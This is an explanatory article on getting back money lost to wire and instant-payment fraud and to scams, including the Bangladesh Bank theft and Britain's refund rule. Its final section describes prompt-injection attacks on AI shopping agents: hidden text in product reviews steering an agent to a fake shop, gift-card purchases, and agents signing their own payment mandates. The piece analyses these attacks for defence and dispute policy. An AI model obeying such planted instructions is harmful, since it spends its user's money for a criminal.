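International wires often pass through several banks, which gives the sender another chance to stop them. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, offers a Stop and Recall service. According to Swift's *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly*, the sender's bank submits a request to a central tracker, which halts the payment if it is still in transit and alerts the bank holding it. That bank can then return the money.

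There is usually little time to recall a fraudulent wire transfer. Swift's *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025) reports that 90% of payments on its network reach the recipient's bank within an hour, while banks take an average of 200 hours to resolve an investigation. The second figure covers every kind of payment query, not just recalls, and Swift sells a product meant to shorten that time. Still, a company that discovers a fraud the next morning will usually be too late to stop the payment, and its bank will have to ask for the money back.

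Also, not all banks use the service. In Swift's case study *J.P. Morgan* (2021), the bank complained that some institutions still sent it cancellation messages directly, which made extra work for its staff. Swift has postponed making the service compulsory for all cancellation messages until November 2027.

Recent rulebooks of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) give banks longer to recall an ordinary euro transfer for fraud than for an error. A sending bank has ten banking business days to recall a duplicate payment or one caused by a technical problem, and 13 months to recall a fraudulent one. The recipient's bank then has 15 banking business days to answer, and it may need its customer's consent to return the money. The longer period helps victims who are slow to notice fraud, but the money will rarely still be in the account after 12 months.

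### The FBI's Kill Chain

American victims can also ask the FBI for help. Its Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, uses a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to ask banks to freeze the money. For money sent abroad, it works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which contacts its counterpart in the other country.

The international procedure used to have strict conditions. According to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from ALTA, the trade body for American title insurers, the wire had to be for at least $50,000 and sent abroad within the last 72 hours, and the bank had to have already issued a Swift recall. The FBI now tells victims to file a complaint whatever the amount. Most cases are domestic. FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to freeze or recover money when victims report the wire to law enforcement within 72 hours.

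The table gives the results for 2025. The FBI publishes the attempted amounts for domestic cases and for all cases, so the international figure is the total minus the domestic amount.

| Kill Chain cases, 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
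| All | 3,900 | $1,163.9 million | $679.0 million | 58% |

The FBI calls the 58% a "success rate", and its brochure calls the domestic 61% a "recovery rate". Both rates measure how much money was frozen, and victims don't get all of that money back. FinCEN reports how much was returned through its own international programme. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million, foreign partners froze $182.2 million, and victims got back $95.5 million of the frozen money, which is about half of the money frozen and 26% of the money reported. Since 2015, victims have received about 56% of the money frozen. Some of the rest may still reach them, since a case can stay open long after the freeze.

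The Kill Chain also handles only a small part of reported fraud. Cybercrime cost Americans about $21 billion in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The $1.16 billion in Kill Chain cases is roughly 5.5% of that, and the money frozen is about 3.2%. That 3.2% greatly understates the chance of freezing an ordinary wire, because many of the other victims paid in cryptocurrency or by another method the procedure doesn't suit. The 58% of Kill Chain money that was frozen probably overstates the chance, since it covers only fraud that someone reported while a freeze still seemed possible.

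The 58% also does not show how much difference the FBI makes, because banks would have frozen some of the money without it. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal impersonating their lawyers. They told their bank, and the real lawyers tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. After the FBI intervened, the recipient's bank confirmed it had the full amount on hold. The FBI may have prompted the hold, or the bank may have acted on the buyers' report without telling anyone.

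### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The best-known failed recall followed a theft that began on Thursday, 4 February 2016. Hackers inside the computers of Bangladesh's central bank used its Swift connection to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept some of its dollars. US prosecutors later said the hackers were working for North Korea.

| What happened to the money | Amount |
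|---|---|
| The hackers requested | $951 million |
| New York did not send | $850 million |
| New York sent | $101 million |
| A bank in Sri Lanka returned | $20 million |
| Accounts in the Philippines received | $81 million |
| Bangladesh later recovered from the Philippines | About $15 million |
| Bangladesh had still not recovered | About $66 million |

Screening before payment saved 89% of the money, though partly by luck. The orders reportedly attracted attention because the Philippine branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list. The Sri Lankan payment came back after a bank handling it noticed a misspelling in the recipient's name.

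The remaining $81 million went to accounts at a branch of the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Manila area. The hackers had timed the theft well. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, and malware had disabled the printer that normally printed the bank's Swift messages. Staff got the messages printing again on Saturday and found queries from New York, but New York had closed for the weekend. Bangladesh Bank sent stop requests to RCBC on Monday, four days after the theft began, but that day was a public holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year.

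Most of the money was still at the branch when it reopened on Tuesday. About $58 million left the accounts that day, although RCBC had already received the stop requests. A money transfer company converted dollars into pesos, then sent money to casinos and gave cash to a gambling promoter. Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos, and once the money was in chips and banknotes, there was no bank account left to freeze.

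Most of the $15 million that Bangladesh recovered came from another casino promoter, who handed it over during official inquiries in the Philippines. Under rules like those for chargebacks, RCBC would have owed the money even after the withdrawals. Instead, Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York in 2019, and RCBC denied responsibility.

### How the chance of recovery falls

Recovery depends on freezing the money before it moves on. The delay includes the time the victim takes to notice the fraud, the time the banks take to pass on the request, and any hours when the right office is closed.

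A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the stolen money remaining in an account leaves every *h* hours. If a freeze takes effect after *D* hours, the share still there is

2^(−*D*/*h*).

If *h* is 24, a freeze after 12 hours catches 71% of the money. If a 48-hour weekend delays the freeze because the victim's bank can't reach anyone, and the criminals can still move money during that time, the share falls to 18%. Nobody has published a figure from which we could determine *h*, and it must vary greatly between criminals, since some empty an account within minutes and others leave the money there for days.

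Each further account makes recovery harder, because someone must trace the money to the next bank and persuade that bank to freeze it. If investigators have a 70% chance of following the money at each transfer, they have only a 34% chance of following it through three. The FBI asks for freezes on these later accounts when it learns of them. It reports that criminals who take over a bank account may send 50 or more payments to different accounts at the same time, so investigators may have to contact many banks at once.

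The available data don't show how fast the chance of recovery falls as time passes. FinCEN doesn't give separate success rates for reports made before and after 72 hours. The old rule excluded later reports from the international Kill Chain, so its data would not have shown what happened to them. The FBI froze about 50% of the money in cases involving victims aged 60 or over, compared with 58% overall, but it doesn't say whether those victims reported later or suffered different kinds of fraud.

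Published data on how many hours passed between each payment and its freeze, and how much money was left by then, would answer much of this for wires. Instant consumer transfers leave even less time to act, since the recipient can have the money within seconds.

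## Scams on instant payments that cannot be recalled

Instant payments move money between bank accounts within seconds, at any hour, every day. Examples include Faster Payments in Britain, Pix in Brazil and SEPA instant transfers in the euro area. People use them to pay rent, builders and friends. The sender generally can't take the money back once it arrives, and by the time a victim realises there has been a fraud, the criminal has often moved the money elsewhere.

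### How the scam works

Suppose a criminal phones a man, claims to work for his bank and says that thieves are emptying his account. To protect his savings, the man must move £9,000 to a "safe account". He opens his banking app, types in the account details the caller gives him and confirms the payment with his fingerprint. His bank deducts £9,000 and sends a message through the payment system, the receiving bank accepts it, and the money is available to spend within seconds. (British banks settle with each other later, in batches, but their customers don't have to wait for that.)

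The receiving account belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account, sometimes without knowing that the money is stolen. The criminals might split the £9,000 between mules at three other banks and then buy cryptocurrency with it. In the last section's model of recovery, if half of the remaining money left the first account every ten minutes, a freeze one hour after the payment would catch less than 2% of the £9,000.

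Strong customer authentication (SCA) doesn't prevent this, because the man is the account holder and believes that the amount and the payee are right. The bank's fraud model is scoring a payment that a genuine customer made on his usual phone, probably at home. The payee is new and the amount is large, but the same is true when someone pays a builder for a new kitchen. A payment by a hijacked AI agent could look just as ordinary.

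The receiving bank may see clearer warning signs, such as £9,000 arriving from a stranger in an account that usually holds £50, followed by an immediate attempt to send it on. But it doesn't know what the man's bank knows about him, and neither bank can hear the phone call.

Scammers also use other stories. The table lists five of the eight types of authorised push payment (APP) fraud that UK Finance tracks, with average losses calculated from its totals.

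| Type of scam, UK, 2025 | Cases | Losses | Average loss per case | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services that never arrive | 175,809 | £118.1 million | £670 | 78% |
| Fake investments | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 | 48% |
| Fake romance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | £6,200 | 67% |
| Impersonating police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5 million | £9,200 | 79% |
| False or altered invoices | 2,305 | £41.3 million | £17,900 | 48% |

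Purchase scams made up 71% of all cases, but investment scams took the most money. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each, so their banks had several chances to notice the fraud. However, repeated payments to the same person may look like help for a partner.

### A low fraud rate with large losses

Credit transfers in the EEA had a fraud rate of 0.001% in 2024, about one-thirtieth of the rate for cards. Even so, the EBA and ECB put fraudulent transfers at €2.5 billion, almost twice the total for cards. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155. Payers manipulated by fraudsters sent most of the stolen money themselves.

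The rate is low partly because companies use transfers to move very large sums. Transfers overall averaged more than €5,000. Britain's Faster Payments has a much higher rate. In the year from October 2024, APP scams took £116 of every £1 million sent, or 1.16 basis points, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

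A low average loss doesn't show how much each victim loses. Suppose a million people each send €20,000 a year by transfer. At a loss rate of 0.1 basis points, they lose €200,000 in total, an average of 20 cents each. But if the typical theft is €2,155, about 93 people each lose that amount and everyone else loses nothing.

Customers bore 85% of fraud losses on EEA credit transfers in 2024, or nearly €1.9 billion. Their share exceeded 80% in all but six countries; in Austria, it was about 59%. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers' share may be high partly because some banks treat every payment that passed strong customer authentication as authorised.

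The EBA and ECB also looked separately at instant euro transfers, whose number grew over three years from under 10% of the number of ordinary transfers to almost 16%. The value of instant transfers rose by 74% and the value of fraud on them by 59%, so the fraud rate by value fell by about 9%. But the number of instant transfers rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the fraud rate by number rose by about 39%.

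Thefts became more common but smaller. The average fraudulent instant transfer fell from €2,299 in early 2022 to €1,332 in late 2024, while the average for ordinary euro transfers stayed near €3,000. The main users of instant transfers were individuals, who have less to steal than companies. The figures are approximate because they leave out eight EU countries and Italy is correcting its data.

### Getting the money back

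The most direct remedy is to find the stolen money and return it, but this rarely works with instant payments. In the first year of Britain's refund rule, victims' banks recovered 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics. They recovered at least some of the money in 28% of claims. No comparable figures exist from before the rule, so it is unclear whether it improved recovery.

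Brazil has built a return procedure into Pix. Under the central bank's rules, a victim has 80 days to dispute a payment. The victim's bank notifies the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is in the account while the two banks examine the case. If they agree that it was fraud, the recipient's bank returns the frozen money. If the account holds too little, the bank can return more as new money arrives, for up to 90 days.

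When the procedure began in 2021, it could recover money only from the first account that received it. The central bank acknowledged that criminals usually emptied that account before the victim complained. It therefore extended the procedure to accounts further along the chain, which was optional for banks from November 2025 and mandatory from February 2026.

For example, a victim might send 1,000 reais to a mule, who passes 600 to a second account and 300 to a third. Under the old procedure, the victim could get back only the 100 reais left in the first account. The new procedure can also recover money from the second and third accounts, but if someone has already withdrawn the 600 in cash, the victim can get back at most 400.

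Following the money also increases the risk of taking it from an innocent person. The holder of the third account might have sold the mule a bicycle for 300 reais, in which case returning the money to the victim would leave the seller without the bicycle or the payment. Sellers need a way to contest a freeze, but this delays refunds to victims.

The Pix procedure is faster and more standardised than a wire recall, but the recipient's bank generally doesn't have to reimburse the victim when the accounts are empty. To measure the extension's effect, Brazil would need to compare the share of disputed money victims recovered before and after February 2026.

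### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund many victims even when the money is gone. Under the voluntary code that this rule replaced, participating banks refunded 68% of their customers' authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2023, while most others refunded 17%.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money to another UK account through Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system for large payments. The victim's bank must normally refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the stolen money must then cover half of the refund. If the man who sent £9,000 has the full excess deducted, he gets £8,900, and the mule's bank owes his bank £4,450.

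A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring its warnings, reporting the scam late, withholding information or refusing to let the bank involve the police. It can't use this exception or deduct the excess if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam. Customers must claim within 13 months of the payment.

The rule excludes international transfers, payments made for unlawful purposes and ordinary disputes with a seller, such as a complaint about poor building work. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless the criminal controlled the receiving account. A criminal can therefore get around the rule by telling the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send that instead.

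Estimates of how much money victims get back depend on which losses the denominator includes:

| Source | Share of losses refunded | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Claims that qualify under the rule |
| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | 65%, up from 54% before the rule | Confirmed scams on Faster Payments, including many that don't qualify |
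| UK Finance, 2025 | 61%, up from 56% in 2024 | All APP fraud, including business and international payments |

The 88% amounts to £316 million, according to PSR (2026), the regulator's summary of banks' returns. Banks settled 82% of claims within five business days. The 65% better reflects a typical victim's chances because it includes losses through cryptocurrency exchanges.

Those chances also depend on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, though Frontier Economics warn that some of the difference comes from how banks keep records. One bank refused more than a quarter of its claims because it judged that the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that exception.

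Refunds shift most of the loss from the victim to the banks, but criminals still keep most of the money. At an 88% refund rate and a 16% recovery rate, criminals keep roughly £84 of every £100 in qualifying claims, of which the two banks bear about £72 and the victim £12. In a card dispute, the acquirer can usually recover the money from the merchant, but these banks can rarely recover theirs from a mule.

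### Refunds in the United States and Europe

Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Britain was still the only country that requires refunds for APP fraud. In the United States, Regulation E covers a payment a criminal makes after tricking a customer into revealing a password, but generally not one the customer is tricked into making.

Victims who pay through Zelle, an instant payment service owned by large American banks, depend mostly on Zelle's own rules for refunds. Since mid-2023, the rules have required banks to refund victims of certain impostors, such as criminals posing as the victim's bank or a government agency. Someone who pays for a puppy that doesn't exist usually gets no refund. The CFPB sued Zelle's operator and three large banks over fraud in December 2024 and dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general then brought her own case against the operator.

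The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would require a bank to refund a consumer deceived by a criminal posing as that bank. The consumer would have to report the scam promptly to the police and the bank. An online platform that failed to remove fraudulent content after learning of it could have to compensate the bank. The man who moved his savings to a "safe account" would probably qualify for a refund, but the victim of a fake investment would not, unless the bank had failed in some other duty.

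Rules limited to impersonation scams would cover only a small part of British losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams. Scams in which the criminal posed as the police or the victim's bank made up less than 10% of these losses in 2025. The narrower rules may still make sense if banks can do more to stop criminals from impersonating them than to judge whether an investment is real.

### Whether Britain's rule reduced fraud

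The rule was also meant to give banks a stronger reason to prevent scams. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses on Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in April to December 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. As a share of the money sent, losses fell by 36%.

UK Finance, however, reported a 19% increase in APP losses in 2025. The PSR explains that the figures differ because Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. UK Finance also includes business and international payments in its total.

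Dates matter most for investment scams because victims can take a long time to report them. Among 594 victims represented by Refundee, a company that helps people claim refunds, the average delay was as long as 18 months. Some of the losses UK Finance counted in 2025 therefore began before the refund rule took effect. A typical victim in this group would also miss the 13-month deadline, although people who hire a claims company may have unusually difficult cases.

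To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. This captured about 80% of the reported losses from the 2023 period but missed many investment scams. UK Finance (2026) objected that the method understates scams that take a long time to discover. The evidence that quickly discovered scams fell is therefore fairly good, but it is too early to know whether investment scams also fell.

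It is also hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics relied partly on differences between banks. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%. This is consistent with the rule working, since the first group faced the largest new bills, but a bank with an unusually bad year often improves the next year anyway.

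Interviews suggest that the rule mattered. One bank that had not joined the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to order a review. The bank then introduced new fraud models, payment holds and checks on incoming money, and lost about half as much as it had forecast. But banks had other reasons to act, including increasingly sophisticated scams, and they may exaggerate how responsibly they responded to a regulator's rule.

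### The feared side effects

Critics worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less careful. This is weak evidence against moral hazard. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. Banks also told Frontier Economics that they found the caution exception hard to use, so the low rejection rate could understate carelessness.

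Another worry was that people would invent scams to claim refunds. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few banks suspected that false claims had increased but couldn't prove it.

The evidence that criminals moved elsewhere is stronger. After several stable years, personal account losses to international APP scams rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and cryptocurrency was becoming more popular.

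Whether the rule was worth its cost depends heavily on displacement. Banks spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on fraud prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If slowly reported scams fell at the same rate as the others, the benefit would be £18 million larger. Even with that £18 million included, if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the net result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

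Frontier Economics thinks the true result is probably positive because fraud might otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but the range depends on two untested assumptions. The range also leaves out the distress scams cause, which a refund doesn't remove, and the time honest customers lose to extra checks.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks can also prevent some scams by showing the customer who owns the receiving account. In Britain, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer types with the name on the account and warns the customer if they don't match. The largest banks introduced it in 2020, covering around 90% of transactions on Faster Payments and CHAPS.

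Checking the account holder's name should work best when the victim knows whom they meant to pay. A company that receives a false invoice can see that the new account doesn't belong to its usual supplier. But a stranger who pretends to sell a car may give the buyer the mule's real name, which will match the account. In the "safe account" scam, the caller can explain the mismatch away as a security measure.

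British figures are consistent with this. Losses to invoice scams fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, while losses to purchase scams rose from £51.1 million to £118.1 million. But banks changed many other things over those years, and people bought more online, so the figures can't show how much fraud the name check prevented.

Most banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since 9 October 2025, the same date by which they had to be able to send instant payments. The latest EBA and ECB figures end in 2024, so they can't yet show the effect.

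### Slowing down suspicious payments

A delay gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to think. It can also end the customer's phone call with the criminal. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that they often had to speak to customers directly to overcome the scammer's influence.

British payment law normally requires a payment to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, although Faster Payments is usually much quicker. Since 30 October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer can hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must use the time to contact the customer or another relevant party, such as the police. It must generally tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

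Direct evidence on these holds is scarce. Several banks introduced or expanded holds while fraud was falling, but the banks also improved their models and warnings, and Frontier Economics didn't measure each change separately. The closest figures come from bank branches, where staff can call the police if a customer seems to be the victim of a scam. UK Finance says this prevented £58.8 million of theft in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, staff called the police about two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come in to pay another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van.

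The £58.8 million is the industry's own estimate, and some of those customers might have changed their minds or lost the money later. A better test would hold a random share of borderline payments, let the rest through, and follow both groups for several months to see how many customers cancelled and how many criminals tried again.

Delays can also harm honest customers, who might lose a flat or leave a builder without wages because a payment is late. The break-even formula for challenges applies here too. If a delay costs a genuine customer £20 and stops half of scams, and the average loss is £2,300, roughly the British APP average, holding a payment is worthwhile when the probability of a scam is above 1.7%, or about one scam for every 57 genuine payments. But a 1.7% chance of fraud may not amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion. Banks can check such payments briefly within the normal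 time limit, but the law may not let them use the longer delay even when it would save more than it costs.

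## Disputing a payment made by a deceived AI agent

A criminal can also deceive an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf. The hijacked agent then pays the wrong person with valid credentials, and the account holder may know nothing about it. Whether the account holder gets the money back depends on how the agent paid and whether the law treats the payment as authorised.

### How an agent pays by card

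On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a payment tool for AI agents that it had built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it, through an agent product called dots (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

Suppose a subscriber who has already stored her card in the wallet asks the agent to buy a camera for about $400. The agent finds one and prepares the checkout. According to Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, the wallet then shows her the merchant, the items, the total, the card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms. She approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and the card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to her real card, though her issuer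 can still decline it. The Paypers reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy.

This design defeats some simple attacks. If a web page contains instructions to send the card number to a criminal, the agent has no real number to send. The token is of little use after the purchase because it works only once, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. If the instructions are to buy $400 of gift cards instead, the user has to approve the purchase and will probably notice that it isn't the camera she asked for.

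The wallet offers much less protection against a purchase that looks right. An attacker might hide text in a product review instructing AI agents to buy only from a shop the attacker runs. The approval screen then shows a suitable camera at a fair price from a shop with a plausible name. The user approves, and no camera arrives. She may have relied on the agent's explanation for choosing the shop, which the hidden text would also have influenced. The attacker could instead have a genuine shop send the camera to a different address, which the user would catch only if the screen shows the address and she checks it.

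The shop and the issuer can still screen the payment for fraud. But OpenAI warns that their systems may reject genuine purchases by agents, and it is working with several fraud-prevention companies to reduce this. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* points out that a retailer that tuned its defences to stop automated checkouts must now distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones. A hijacked agent is especially hard to distinguish because it is normally a wanted bot and uses a real customer's card.

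OpenAI expects users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. If a user allowed $500 a week and checked her statement once a month, a hijacked agent could spend about $2,000 before she noticed.

### Signed instructions

When users no longer approve each purchase, shops and banks need another way to check what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records that reveal any later tampering. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions before the agent chooses anything, or closed, covering one final purchase.

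For the camera, the user might set a maximum of $450 and specify the features she wants. She reviews and consents to these conditions on a screen that AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, then signs the open mandate. The agent then finds a camera, and the shop returns the final order. The shop must verify that the agent is allowed to buy those items, and its payment processor must verify that the payment credential covers that order. UCP, a related standard for agents and shops, requires the closed mandate to include the shop's signature on the order, so neither side can later change the price unnoticed.

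However, AP2 allows either the user or the agent to authorise the final purchase. A hijacked agent could therefore approve a $449 camera from the criminal's shop, and every signature would be valid. The user could prevent this by limiting the agent to three shops she trusts, but the agent might then miss a better offer elsewhere.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, objects more broadly that a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood their preferences or acted in the user's interest. She wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept and when the agent must consult the user.

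The card networks have added their own controls. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa ties each token to a specific agent, which should make a stolen token useless to any other agent. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent that holds the token.

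American Express published a similar framework in October 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the agent's software sends the customer's approved instructions to American Express before the agent can get a card token. The issuer can then check the purchase against those instructions at the time of payment, instead of reconstructing them during a dispute.

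Visa executive Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that disputes might change when the shopper's intent and the merchant's processing were both right but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Prompt injection is one such problem.

### Whether the payment was authorised

The main American payment rules don't specifically address AI agents, so lawyers have to apply rules written for people. Although those rules are fairly clear, it is uncertain how they apply to a hijacked agent.

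Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But, as with a credit card lent to a relative, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, PIN or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

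A legal article on Mondaq argues that the same rule applies when the third party is an AI, and calls the question "largely settled" between a user and a bank. That reading is reasonable for an agent that exceeds its instructions, but less clearly right for a hijacked one. The user gave her credentials to the agent, not to the attacker, and Regulation E does protect people whose card or password a criminal obtained by fraud. She could argue that the attacker initiated the payment through her agent. The bank could reply that the attacker never had her credentials and that software she chose made the payment. The regulation's text doesn't settle whether a hijacked agent still counts as the user's representative or has become the attacker's tool.

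The test under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the person may act for her. An honest shop that receives an order from a registered agent with a valid token has good reason to believe this, even if an attacker has hijacked the agent, but a criminal who runs the shop and planted the instructions has no such reason. The lawyers on Mondaq consider apparent authority only arguable even when no attacker is involved.

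Under Regulation Z, credit-card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, regardless of who authorised the payment. Regulation E gives debit-card customers no equivalent right.

For wires and most business transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a confirmation code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody at the company authorised it. The customer can avoid being bound by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with its payments nor from someone who had gained access through its systems. A company would struggle to prove this if its own AI agent had logged in with the company's password and sent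 the money.

All these arguments are harder to make for a user who approved the exact purchase with her fingerprint, as ChatGPT Wallet requires. She would probably have to complain about the goods instead of claiming that the payment was unauthorised.

### One $400 purchase, paid five ways

Agents may also use payment methods other than cards. The roadmap in an earlier version of AP2 included instant bank transfers and digital currencies. The payment method could matter a great deal to someone whose agent has been hijacked.

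Suppose an American user lets her agent spend up to $450 on a camera without asking her again. A hidden instruction sends the agent to a criminal's fake shop, where it pays $400, and nothing arrives. The table shows what would probably happen with each of five payment methods.

| Payment method | Who can return the money | Time limit | Best ground | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
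| Credit card | Issuer, which can use a chargeback | 60 days from the statement by law; usually 120 days from expected delivery under Visa's rules | Goods never arrived | Fake shop or its acquirer |
| Debit card | Issuer, through a chargeback | Usually 120 days from expected delivery under Visa's rules | Goods never arrived | Fake shop or its acquirer, or the user if the issuer won't file |
| Instant transfer | Recipient's bank, if the money is still there | Often minutes in practice; 60 days from the statement for a legal claim | Unauthorised payment, which the bank may dispute | User |
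| Wire | Recipient's bank, if it agrees or a court orders it | Often hours or a few days in practice | Mistaken payment to someone not entitled to it | User |
| Stablecoin | Recipient, or sometimes the coin's issuer after a freeze | Often minutes in practice | Theft | User |

The credit-card user can dispute the payment by saying that the camera never came, without proving that anyone hijacked her agent. If the shop has vanished, the acquirer must cover the chargeback. The debit-card user can ask for the same chargeback, but she has a weaker legal right to a refund if her bank refuses.

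With an instant transfer, the criminal would probably have moved the money already. At the 16% British recovery rate, she would get back $64. Zelle's refund rules usually exclude purchases like this one. Britain's refund rule was written for people deceived into paying, and it is unclear whether it would cover people whose software was deceived.

A company's agent might pay a $400 invoice by wire transfer, though few people would buy a camera that way. The company's bank could ask for the money back, but if the recipient's bank refused, legal costs would soon exceed $400.

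A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The agent's software signs the transfer, and once the network confirms it, the sender can't cancel it. Some issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, usually after a request from the police or a court. The criminal may have exchanged the tokens for something else before the freeze, and a freeze alone doesn't return anything to the victim.

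Even on a credit card, the result would be different if the agent had bought $400 of gift cards from an honest retailer and emailed the codes to the attacker. The retailer would have delivered what the agent ordered, so the user would have to show that the purchase was unauthorised. If she succeeded, the issuer would refund her and could try to charge the retailer. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the retailer can avoid the loss by proving that the purchase was properly authorised and authenticated, leaving the issuer to bear it. If the issuer rejected her claim, she would lose the $400.

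### Hijacked or mistaken

An agent can also buy the wrong thing when no attacker is involved. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of an agent that buys non-refundable red shoes for a customer who asked for green ones. He said the company would credit the customer.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms of the protection, which applies to US credit cards that the company issues. American Express must have registered the agent and received instructions that the customer authenticated, and the purchase must have departed from those instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs the mistake caused. It may reject claims when the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" camera.

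The company worded this as a future benefit, and ABC Money reported in October 2026 that the full terms were still to come. ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's agent payment system, but it is unclear whether the protection already covers purchases made through it.

Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, reports that American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud and one caused by an agent's misunderstanding as agent error. The customer should get a refund either way, but a merchant can lose the money in a fraud dispute, whereas American Express says it will protect merchants from chargebacks for agent errors. A merchant would therefore prefer a finding of agent error, while American Express could save money by finding fraud.

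It may be hard to find out which happened. Another group of lawyers on Mondaq distinguish between a genuine agent that misread its instructions, one controlled by a criminal, and a criminal's agent posing as genuine. They warn that these can look alike early in a dispute. The signed mandate shows what the user asked for but not why the agent bought something else, so investigators would also need the agent's record of the pages it read. If the attacker deleted the review and nobody had saved its text, a hijacking could look like an error.

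Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that stolen credentials and forged agent identities resemble familiar kinds of fraud, and that disputes over an agent's authority are harder. In a prompt injection attack, a criminal causes the payment, as in ordinary fraud, but the credentials and the agent are genuine, so the bank sees only a dispute over the agent's authority.

Hijacking can also be hard to distinguish from advertising. A false claim that a camera is waterproof misleads an agent just as it would mislead a person. Hidden text ordering AI agents to ignore the user's budget is a prompt injection. A visible sentence saying that AI shopping assistants should recommend the camera is somewhere in between.

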